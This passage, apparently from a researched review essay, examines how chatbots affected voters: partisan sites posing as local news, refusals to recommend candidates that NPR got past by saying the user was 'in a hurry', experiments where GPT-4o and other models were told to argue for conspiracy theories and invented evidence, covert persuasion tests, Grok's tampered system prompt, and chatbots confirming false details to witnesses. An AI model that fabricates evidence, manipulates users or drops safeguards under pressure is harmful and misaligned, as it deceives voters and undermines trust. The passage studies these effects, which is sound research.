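Chatbots used less reliable sources for questions about candidates, which have no official answer, than for questions about voting procedure. In ISD's study, 60% of the citations in answers about voting procedure were to government sites and 25% were to civic nonprofits, and no model tended to cite partisan sites. In Dewey Square's study, chatbots generally used less trustworthy sites when the question repeated an opponent's criticism of a candidate.

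NewsGuard published an audit in Politico magazine on 25 September 2026 of 168 answers that seven chatbots gave to questions about election races. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site that looks like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the result, as it does in its audits of propaganda. An answer can also cite a partisan site for something true, so the 48.2% is not an error rate.

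NPR found a similar rate in its own test of ChatGPT, published on 30 October. ChatGPT cited a network of such sites in 19 answers about competitive House races, roughly half of the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026). When NPR asked which candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first for having the "most detailed published affordability plan". It cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, which describes itself as reporting on southwest Michigan but had published 16 stories, all about McCann.

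The Beacon is one of ten sites that each promote a single Democrat. The security firm VisionHeight identified them as part of a group of 37 sites, most of which favour Democrats. NPR could not find out who runs them.

Republicans use the same method. One Nation, a group that backs Republicans in the Senate, runs at least six sites that look like local news in states with important Senate races, according to Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites*. The web address for one of them, the Alaska Navigator, was registered in March 2026, but the site carried an article dated January, which made it look more established than it was. The site's source code showed that the article was added with FakerPress, a tool for filling websites with dummy text.

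These sites mislead people mainly about who is speaking. A voter who knew that the Beacon covered nobody but McCann would have given its praise less weight, even if everything it published about him was true and he had the most detailed plan online. If the stories contain a falsehood, a chatbot that repeats it makes a retrieval error, as with the Pravda network. A House race can also be a data void, in which one site with 16 articles makes up much of what a search finds.

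Campaigns also write for chatbots openly, a practice that Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, calls generative engine optimization. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a test in which the marketing company Evertune compared chatbots' answers about the two candidates for the Senate in Georgia. The chatbots kept citing the website of Jon Ossoff, the Democratic incumbent, which had "detailed" and "clearly labeled" pages on each issue. Evertune advises campaigns to treat their websites as reference works as well as fundraising tools, and to start a page with a problem, as a voter's question would. It also recommends repeating the same message in campaign material, official records and the press, because models are then more likely to reproduce it coherently.

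Consultants have begun to grade campaign websites on their performance in AI search, as in Campaigns & Elections' *The ‘Do My Own Research’ Voter Has a New Research Assistant*. It isn't clear how much their advice helps. A Democratic-aligned public relations firm commissioned Evertune's study, both companies work in this business, and a sitting senator would attract more citations than a challenger anyway. A better test would be to rewrite a random half of a campaign's pages and see whether chatbots cited those more often.

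A clear page on a candidate's own website is not dishonest, and it may make a chatbot's answers more accurate because less about the candidate's views is left to guesswork. But if only one candidate in a race has such pages, the chatbot's answer may favour that candidate without containing any error.

### Recommendations after a refusal

Some voters want to be told whom to vote for. NPR posed as three voters to test five chatbots on races in New York, including those for governor and attorney general. The voters were a liberal in Brooklyn who cared most about abortion rights, an independent in Brooklyn worried about the cost of living, and a conservative in the west of the state who opposed gun regulations.

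All five chatbots refused at first. NPR got past most of the refusals by telling the chatbots that the user was "in a hurry". After two or three prompts, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Meta AI gave both the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates who matched their views. Grok first said "I can't and won't tell you whom to vote for", then later said "Here's a simple, quick list". Gemini never gave a list, and no chatbot gave one to the independent. That may be because the independent was concerned about the cost of living, which candidates of both parties promise to lower.

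Tim Chambers of Dewey Square told NPR that the research team calls these "leaky refusals". Ahmed said a rule against recommending candidates "has to work every time". OpenAI replied that NPR had set out to elicit a particular response and that most voters do not use ChatGPT this way. Anthropic said that Claude's lists were responses to the criteria in the prompts, and that it had recently updated Claude's default instructions to improve its replies to requests for voting advice.

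OpenAI is right that three personas can't show what most voters experience. But telling a chatbot that you are in a hurry is easy, and at least one real voter got a recommendation about as easily. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat named Taylor who asked Claude about the primary for mayor of Los Angeles. Claude at first declined to tell her whom to vote for. She then asked for strategic options, because she wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt from finishing in the top two and advancing to the general election. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a city council member.

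An official record can show that a statement is false but not that a recommendation is wrong. Whether a voter should choose the candidate who supports abortion rights depends on what that voter values. The reasons for a recommendation can still be false, for instance if the candidate doesn't hold the view the chatbot describes. They can also be poor. If Bass was already certain of a place in the top two, a vote for Raman would have done more to keep Pratt out. Bass and Raman both advanced, so the advice did Taylor no harm.

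An accuracy test would therefore miss most of what could go wrong with voting advice. A chatbot could favour one party's candidates in close cases while getting every fact right, and experiments have found that conversations with chatbots can change political views. Tech Policy Press proposes independent audits of the advice and of the companies' rules for it, without prescribing a "right" way to vote. An audit could give a chatbot the same voter preferences many times, swap the candidates' parties, and check whether the recommendations changed.

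Strict refusal also has a drawback. Many printed voter guides match candidates to a voter's stated views, and without such help in a little-known race, a voter may guess or leave the ballot blank. Refusing at first and then giving in when the user insists is harder to defend, because it gives the most persistent users advice that the company has decided not to offer.

### How many voters asked, and what happened to them

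Few US voters used chatbots to look up election information. Wilkins cites a Pew Research Center survey from late October in which 8% said they had. Anthropic told NPR that in a week in late September, people asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about one in 10,000 US conversations. That figure leaves out questions about deadlines and polling places, and it can't be converted into a number of people without the total number of conversations.

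Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* counts about 40,000 prompts a week in August about the midterms. This is hard to reconcile with Pew's survey. Even if there are only 100 million voters, 8% of them is 8 million people, who would need almost four years to ask one question each at that rate. Use probably rose sharply as the election approached, and Evertune's count may cover only part of it.

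As a rough illustration, if 8 million people each asked one question about how to vote and 5.9% of the answers could mislead them, about 470,000 people would have received such an answer. Far fewer would have lost their vote, because many of the 8 million in fact asked only about candidates, and many of the others were already registered or saw the right date on a letter from their election office.

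Nobody seems to have identified a voter who missed a deadline because of a chatbot. The studies of wrong answers used questions from researchers, so they had no voters to follow. Other research suggests that using AI might help people on balance. The AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports that people in Britain who researched political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as those who used a search engine. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 US voters, in which people who used an AI guide built on data from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections, reported a stronger intention to vote. But that guide drew on a vetted source, and people who intend to vote don't always do so.

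Election offices already hold some of the data that could show whether chatbots' wrong answers harmed voters. Arizona's counties could count the voters who tried to confirm their signatures on 9 or 10 November, after the real deadline but before the one that five of the six models gave. Some of these voters would have been late for other reasons or misled by an old web page, so the counties would also have to ask where they got the date. Offices elsewhere could ask people who registered too late or went to the wrong polling place where they got their information.

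This would miss anyone who believed a false answer and did not vote. To find them, researchers could randomly assign people to use either a chatbot or a search engine to look up how to vote, then check public records of who voted.

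## Chatbots instructed to argue for false claims

The studies of voting information counted wrong answers but did not measure whether anyone believed them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured belief in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They told a chatbot to argue for a false claim and asked people what they thought of the claim before and after talking to it.

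### Conspiracy theories, for and against

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how confident they were that it was true, from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Popular topics included the Kennedy assassination and the Moon landings. Costello and colleagues kept only people whose ratings fell between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned them to a model that argued for or against the theory. Conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes. An AI fact-checker classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

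The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the research group FAR.AI had retrained to refuse almost no requests. The researchers' instructions allowed it to make up evidence. On average, people's confidence in a theory rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects could be due to chance. The experiment had no control group that talked about something else, but earlier studies with the same method had found almost no change in such groups.

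The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, and OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference. The model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the retrained version had, and raised participants' confidence in it by 11.9 points. One participant was unsure whether the government was controlling people's behaviour with "chemtrails", supposed chemicals in the white trails behind aircraft. GPT-4o said that it was and made up evidence, and the participant's confidence rose from 49 to 99.

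In the first experiment, few people's belief in a theory changed by 40 points or more. Of those who heard the case for the theory, 7% moved that far towards it, while 16% of those who heard the case against moved that far away. The false case left many people slightly more convinced, and the case against led a smaller number to drop the theory almost entirely.

People also liked the misleading model better. In both experiments, they rated its arguments as stronger and said it gave them more new information. They also found it more collaborative than the model that argued against the theory, and no more biased. The paper's abstract agrees, but one sentence pooling the results reports the opposite, so the figures for the individual experiments are safer to rely on. Costello and colleagues suggest that the misleading model may have seemed friendlier because it supported an idea the user already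 found half plausible, while the other model had to challenge it. If so, a user's good impression of a chatbot is not evidence that it is telling the truth.

### Misleading people with true statements

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, whichever side it took. The AI fact-checker scored GPT-4o's claims from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted any claim below 40 as false.

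| Version of GPT-4o | False claims when arguing for the theory | Change in confidence after arguing for | Change in confidence after arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained to refuse almost nothing | 26.5% | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary | 22.8% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary, told to be accurate | 5.9% | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Telling GPT-4o to leave out false claims cut the effect of arguing for a theory by roughly two-thirds and barely changed the effect of arguing against one. GPT-4o left out most of the false claims, so it must have been able to identify them to some extent. Those claims therefore differ from the court cases that ChatGPT invented for Steven Schwartz, who had asked for real ones.

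An earlier version of the paper reports that GPT-4o did not really promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to do so accurately. Sometimes it began by supporting the theory and ended up arguing against it as it listed the facts, and these conversations lowered people's confidence by 14.4 points on average. But even when it followed its instructions, the model was much less persuasive.

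The remaining increase did not depend on false claims. Even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations in the third experiment, confidence in the theory rose by 8.2 points. Psychologists call it paltering when someone uses true statements to create a false impression. For example, a chatbot could lead someone to believe in chemtrails by correctly explaining that governments have paid for aircraft to seed clouds, while leaving out that the trails behind airliners are condensed water.

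Paltering is hard to catch by comparing individual statements with a source, as researchers did for news answers and voting information. Auditors would also need to consider what a reasonable person would conclude from the whole answer. The EBU's journalists came close to this when they judged whether an answer gave enough context.

### Correction after the conversation

To avoid leaving participants misled, Costello and colleagues added a correction for everyone who had heard the case for a theory. These participants read that the AI might have lied, then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o that rebutted the false claims from the first conversation. In the first experiment, this lowered confidence in the theory by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, confidence ended 3.2 points below its starting level. The participant who had been almost certain about chemtrails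 ended with a confidence of 10.

The correction did not fully undo the effect of the misleading conversation, though. People who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting confidence in the first experiment and 12.9 points below it in the second. People who heard the false case and then the correction ended up 6 to 10 points more confident in the theory than those who heard only the case against it. The corrective conversation had the narrower task of answering particular claims, which could explain some of the difference.

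Few people outside a laboratory get such a good correction. It came within minutes, addressed exactly what the participant had heard, and came after the researchers admitted that the chatbot might have deceived the participant.

Because everyone received the correction, nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted. In an earlier study by Costello and others, people who had talked to a chatbot that used true arguments against their conspiracy theory still believed it less two months later, according to Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024). A false belief might last just as long, or it might fade sooner because people keep running into evidence against it. Testing this ethically would be hard, since researchers would have to leave people misled for weeks.

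### One model refused, and few people shared the falsehood

The fourth experiment tested four newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4) with their developers' usual safeguards. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, but the other three did not. Since GPT-4o had agreed nearly every time, OpenAI had evidently found a way to make its models refuse. All four models now have successors, so the result is weak evidence of which company's chatbot is safest today.

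A model's refusal to argue for false claims protects people only if someone who wants to deceive them has to use that model with its safeguards on. FAR.AI removed GPT-4o's safeguards by retraining it, and a government or company with its own model can leave them out.

Costello and colleagues also asked participants in this experiment to write an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. Other models rated each post's stance from 0 (against the theory) to 100 (for it). The researchers combined the two answers into a score:

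score = (stance − 50) × likelihood of sharing.

A post rated 80 that its author was 60% likely to share would score (80 − 50) × 0.6 = 18. A post rated 20 with the same likelihood would score −18, and a post that nobody would share would score zero, however extreme it is.

The models that argued against a theory had a large effect on these posts, while those that argued for one had little. The main analysis gives each of the four models equal weight, so GPT-5.2's refusals must have lowered the average effect of arguing for a theory. But a large effect in the other three would probably still have shown in the average. People may have hesitated to post a theory they only half believed because it could embarrass them. If they behave the same way on real social media, a chatbot that misleads its users may spread a falsehood less widely than the change in their beliefs suggests.

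### Why persuasive models made more false claims

A chatbot can use false claims to argue for a policy, even when people could disagree about the policy without either side being wrong. Most political arguments are of this kind. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured how often chatbots made false claims when 76,977 adults in Britain talked to one of 19 models about political issues. In the main group, the model tried to persuade each person of a particular view, and the researchers compared people's opinions afterwards with those of a control group.

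The models were most persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. This instruction moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to persuade, and it worked better than storytelling or appeals to moral values. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point.

When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o concentrated on evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation therefore rose from about two to at least nine. Extra training to make models more persuasive also made them somewhat less accurate. In the most persuasive combination of settings, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

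Hackenburg and colleagues found little evidence that lying made the models more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive. Telling one model to fabricate information did not make it significantly more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. More likely, people respond to the number of factual claims, and a model that has to produce many claims for one side runs short of accurate ones.

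Developers can avoid this trade-off at least sometimes. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same training, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. Another kind of training made models more accurate without making them less persuasive.

The subject probably helps explain why this result differs from the conspiracy experiments, in which an instruction to be accurate made GPT-4o much worse at promoting a theory. Many true facts support either side of a debate about taxes, but far fewer support the claim that the Moon landing was faked. Requiring accuracy should therefore reduce a chatbot's persuasiveness most when the conclusion is false. The number of claims doesn't explain the drop in the conspiracy experiments, because conversations contained about 12 substantive claims with or without the instruction, though that average covers both sides of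 the argument and could hide some change.

### Debaters, canvassers and the volume of claims

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several models with 295 human persuaders in text conversations about British policy issues. The people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

The models were more persuasive than every group, moving opinion by 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public and 4.6 points more than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but this did not make them significantly more persuasive.

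Speed explains much of the models' advantage over the debaters. The models wrote an average of 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write short messages at human speed, their advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

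The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also seemed largely unable to tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. As with the lawyers who trusted ChatGPT's detailed court opinions, detail seems to have persuaded people whether or not it was true.

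In the last experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21p, and talking to professional fundraisers by about 7p. A pound is a small amount, but the money was real, so AI persuasion affected behaviour as well as survey answers.

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The conversations about Save the Children had no detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month, so a persuasive conversation could still matter if it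 took place shortly before someone voted or made a purchase.

In all these experiments, participants were paid to discuss a subject that the researchers had chosen or approved. Many participants in the 2025 study stayed longer than required, so they had some interest in the conversation, but they would probably not have started a ten-minute debate about government policy with a chatbot on their own.

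### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the effect of a chatbot that can only try to persuade users when an opportunity arises. They built a chatbot with the features of a commercial one, including web search and voice, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot. Velez and colleagues then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the next eight weeks.

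In one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was told to bring the policy up only where it fitted naturally, for example in conversations about jobs or the economy. The other two groups used an ordinary version of the chatbot. At the end, one of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

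Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues estimated that in a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert argument would have shifted the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21 points. The 1-point estimate is uncertain, and the true shift could easily be zero.

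The chatbot seldom had a chance to discuss basic income. The researchers had picked the subject because it connects to everyday worries about money and work, but only about 3.4% of conversations in the covert group mentioned it. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered it. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the covert group still never saw the policy mentioned. Abortion and immigration would have given the chatbot even fewer chances, since they came up in 0.04% and 0.3% of conversations.

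### What separates the experiments

Lack of exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot's argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives an estimate for the people who heard the argument because they were in the group:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

That is twice the overall effect but only about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The calculation assumes that the covert instruction changed opinions only through these conversations.

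The arguments were also much shorter. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in an open one. A chatbot that mentions a policy in passing while helping with a budget can't present the many facts that made the models in the other experiments persuasive. Hearing such remarks more often did not seem to change opinions more either. People whose earlier conversations suggested many openings for the chatbot heard its argument more than twice as often as people with few expected openings, but their opinions moved no further.

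Timing probably matters too. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation within minutes, whereas some of the covert remarks were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had given the chatbot a chance to make a covert remark in the previous 24 hours, the effect of being in the covert group was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure. These people may differ from the rest in other ways, but the result is consistent with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that such effects fade.

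Both models in the experiment could be more persuasive than this. In a separate test with other participants, each substantially changed opinions on basic income in a single open conversation. Earlier in the main study, Velez and colleagues had also paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to favour it. This moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a chatbot that gave both sides, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later. So a hidden instruction can work fairly well once people are talking about the subject, but it is harder to get them to talk about it.

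Persuasion was in some ways easier in the experiment than it would normally be, because few Americans have firm views on basic income and participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week. But participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which made persuasion harder. A company determined to influence its users could also do more than the experiment did, by training a model to persuade, choosing biased sources for it or letting it argue more forcefully.

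Although the chatbot was restrained, the covert group was slightly more likely to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not use it detectably less during the eight weeks. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would risk losing customers if it pushed harder. This is plausible, but a shift of about 0.13 points on a five-point scale is a small deterrent.

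A more important limit is that support for basic income is an opinion. The chatbot had to change a view that the user already held, on a subject the user had not raised. Someone who asks when the polls close has raised the subject and usually has no view to defend, so a company would need only one false sentence to deceive them. The covert experiment therefore gives little reassurance about false answers to direct questions. The conspiracy experiments don't measure the effect of such answers either, because they gave the model several minutes to make a case.

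### Grok and "white genocide"

For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up the false claim that white South Africans are the victims of a genocide. It did this in public replies on the social network X, often to people who had asked about something else. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), one of them was a baseball podcast that had asked for the player Gunnar Henderson's statistics.

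xAI explained the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time. The change told Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", which xAI said broke its policies. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company added that whoever did it had got around its process for reviewing such changes. It reversed the change and promised new checks on its employees, a monitoring team that would work around the clock, and public system prompts.

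In its explanation, xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted. Outsiders can't judge why the change was made without knowing who made it. Musk has accused South African politicians of "openly pushing for genocide of white people", but that is no evidence that he ordered the change. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025), so its review process had apparently failed twice in three months.

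Grok's own explanations were no more useful. When a user asked why it was obsessed with the subject, it answered that it had been "instructed by my creators at xAI", SpaceDaily reports. It later told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote such ideas, according to eWeek. Both answers may have been reasonable given the text the model had at the time. The first agrees with xAI's account of the changed system prompt, and xAI may already have removed the instruction before the second. A model retains no record of an earlier system prompt, so its denial is not evidence that the instruction never existed. A chatbot can also confabulate an account of its own instructions.

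Someone at xAI seems to have deliberately changed what Grok would say, so the false claims count as disinformation if that person knew they were false. It isn't known whether anyone believed them. Most people who saw the replies had good reason to be suspicious, because Grok had, for example, answered a question about baseball by talking about South Africa. If Grok had been instructed to bring up the claims only when users asked about South Africa, far fewer people would have seen them, but the change might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

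Public system prompts make this kind of interference easier to spot, if the published version is the one in use. But they don't show what a company has taught a model in training, and they don't prevent bad instructions. In July 2025, Grok praised itself under the name "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from its system prompt after the outcry, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

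Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders check the answers instead. An auditor could ask a chatbot the same questions every day and look for a sudden change in how often it brings up politics or which side it favours. This would have detected Grok's replies within hours. It could also detect a subtler instruction, but only if the auditor asked about the subject it concerned. A change to the notes many chatbots keep about their users would be even harder to find, because an auditor with a new account would never see its effect.

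## False memories after a conversation with a machine

Unlike the persuasion experiments, which measured beliefs, memory experiments test what people remember seeing, hearing or reading. People can misremember these things without anyone having argued with them.

In 1974, the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. People gave higher speeds when the question used the word "smashed" than when it used "hit". In a second experiment, people who had heard "smashed" were more likely to report a week later that they had seen broken glass, although the film showed none. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) reviews later research on this misinformation effect, in which false information after an event makes people's memory of it less accurate. Often people remember a detail but forget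 where they got it. The risk grows when the false information comes long after the event or is repeated.

False details can also pass between people as they reminisce. Henry Roediger and colleagues called this "the social contagion of memory", according to *How social interactions affect emotional memory accuracy*. In their procedure, a participant and a confederate secretly working for the researchers look at the same scenes and take turns recalling them. The confederate adds a few things that were not there, and participants later report having seen some of them. *Explorations in the social contagion of memory* found that this happened even when researchers had explicitly warned participants about it. A real confederate also had more influence than a simulated one, which might suggest that people are less open to false details from a machine.

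### The robot that supplied wrong words

In *Unavoidable Social Contagion of False Memory From Robots to Humans*, Huang, Cheng and Rajaram used a social robot as the confederate in two experiments with 120 people in total. The robot occasionally gave participants wrong words before a recognition test, in which people judge whether they have seen each item before. Participants falsely remembered 77% of these words, which were emotionally neutral and so not especially memorable. The robot influenced people as much as humans did.

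The robot caused only part of that 77%, because people in any recognition test wrongly accept some new words that nobody has suggested to them. If they would have accepted 20% of the planted words anyway (an invented figure), the robot's effect would be 57 percentage points. The comparison with humans avoids this problem, but with so few participants, only a fairly large difference would have been visible.

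The researchers also had the robot express doubt about its own information. A single warning made no difference. More frequent warnings about particular words made people more cautious overall but did not keep those words out of their memories. Cautious people are less willing to accept any word, including ones they really saw, so caution alone does not help them tell true memories from false ones.

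Huang and colleagues recommend that conversational agents avoid giving uncertain information or, failing that, warn users often. The first recommendation amounts to abstaining, which most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined do not reward. Chatbot users have an advantage over the robot's listeners because they can reread what the chatbot wrote.

### The robbery and the police chatbot

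In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested a chatbot that interviewed witnesses. They showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery in a shop, had them play Pac-Man for two and a half minutes, and divided them into four groups of 50. The control group answered no questions at this stage. A second group filled in a questionnaire with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. A third group got the same questions from a chatbot that followed a fixed script. The fourth group's chatbot also asked these questions, but used GPT-4 to comment on the answers. The researchers told both chatbot groups that they were talking to an "AI police chatbot".

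One misleading question was whether there was a security camera in front of the store where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. Loftus, who worked on the study, says in The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality* that slipping a falsehood into a seemingly unrelated question is one of the most powerful ways to manipulate memory.

The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to confirm the false details. When one participant answered yes to the question about the camera, the chatbot replied that this was correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and praised the participant's attention to detail. Another participant was unsure whether any of the robbers had a tattoo. The chatbot answered that this did "not coincide with the records we have", and the participant later reported having seen the tattoo, which did not exist.

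After another short break, everyone answered 25 questions about what they had seen, on a scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". The researchers counted any answer on the "yes" side about one of the five false details as a false memory. Nearly all the participants answered the same questions again a week later.

| Group | False memories out of five, same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
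| No misleading questions | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Questionnaire | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 1.82 | 1.84 |

People in the GPT-4 group accepted an average of 1.82 of the five false details, or 36.4%, which is the best-known figure from this experiment. Chan and colleagues sometimes describe it as the share of users who were misled, but that share cannot be calculated from the average. The same average could come from everyone accepting about two false details, or from 36.4% of people accepting all five and the rest none. The number of false memories varied too little from person to person for the second to be true, so more than 36.4% of the group probably had at least one.

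The control group had some false memories without being asked any misleading questions, so the GPT-4 chatbot added about 1.3 false memories out of a possible five. The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the questionnaire, which suggests that asking the questions in a chat matters little. GPT-4's confirmations probably mattered more, although the evidence that it caused more false memories than the scripted chatbot is fairly weak (p = 0.04).

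A week later, the GPT-4 group had as many false memories as before, but the other groups had more. The gap between the GPT-4 chatbot and the questionnaire fell by about half, from 0.74 to 0.38. The memory test may have contributed by asking directly about details such as the tattoo, which the control group had not encountered before.

Chan and colleagues also report that the GPT-4 group was about twice as confident in its false memories as the control group. Their scoring makes this hard to interpret. Every answer that counted as a false memory scored 1, 2 or 3 for confidence, yet the control group averaged 0.475. That is possible only if the average included zeros for people with no false memories. A group with more false memories would therefore have a higher average even if its members were no more confident in each one.

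Some answers counted as false memories may also have been deference. A participant who had just read that police records mentioned a tattoo might have answered "yes" because the records seemed more reliable than their own memory. Participants were asked what they had seen, but even the mildest "yes" counted as a false memory.

### Interviews without false details

A chatbot can also help witnesses. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, had a chatbot use neutral questions to take a short first account from volunteers acting as witnesses. This made their memories more accurate in a full interview a week later, and they invented fewer details. The harm in the robbery experiment therefore came from what the chatbot's instructions made it ask and confirm, and a police force could avoid much of it by checking the questions.

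In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) had people use a chatbot more as they normally would. They showed 28 people a 36-second video of a robbery and let them use GPT-4 however they liked to write a witness statement. For 15 of them, the researchers had told GPT-4 to follow a protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses, so that it would ask what colour a vehicle was but not whether it was red. The other 13 used GPT-4 without special instructions. Some people submitted a statement written entirely by GPT-4.

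An hour later, both groups answered about 24 of 50 questions about the video correctly. The group without the protocol judged the intruder more harshly, but this difference may be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues compared the groups on four kinds of judgement, and only this one differed significantly (p = 0.043). With four independent comparisons, there is almost a one in five chance of at least one significant difference even if the groups are the same. Everyone used GPT-4, so the experiment cannot show whether using it made people's memories better or worse than writing alone would have.

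### A misleading summary or a misleading chat

People more often ask a chatbot about an article than about a robbery. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) gave 180 people an article to read and then assigned them to one of five groups. One group did nothing further. The others read an honest or a misleading summary of the article, or discussed it with an honest or a misleading chatbot.

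Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that the articles were about elections in Thailand, drug development and shoplifting in Britain. The misleading versions of GPT-4o mixed false points with true ones. Afterwards, participants said whether each of 15 points, five of them false, had appeared in the original article.

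People who talked to the misleading chatbot remembered the most false points and the fewest true ones. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that the misleading summary also increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase was too small to rule out chance. Each group had only 36 people, so the summary may well have had an effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

The chatbot may have caused more false memories than the summary because it repeated itself. A summary normally makes each false point once, while a chatbot can return to it several times. Repetition makes false memories more likely even without a conversation, so a fairer comparison would have both groups read each falsehood the same number of times.

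Participants who got a false point wrong had attributed it to the article. They did not necessarily believe it, since people can remember reading a claim they think is nonsense. But attributing false claims to an article could harm news organisations. Many people in the BBC's survey already partly blamed the source for mistakes in an AI summary, and people who forget that they read the summary might blame the source entirely.

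The same group at the MIT Media Lab ran both this experiment and the one with the police chatbot. In a third experiment, with 200 people, they edited photographs with AI and turned the results into short videos. People who saw these videos had about twice as many false recollections of the original pictures as people who saw the originals again. In its overview of the three studies, the lab concludes that AI systems "possess an unprecedented capacity to shape and distort human memory". However, none of the three compared AI with a person doing the same thing. Huang and colleagues did, and their robot had no more influence than humans. No independent team seems to have repeated either of the MIT chatbot experiments, and both used models that are now very old.

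### Forgetting where a claim came from

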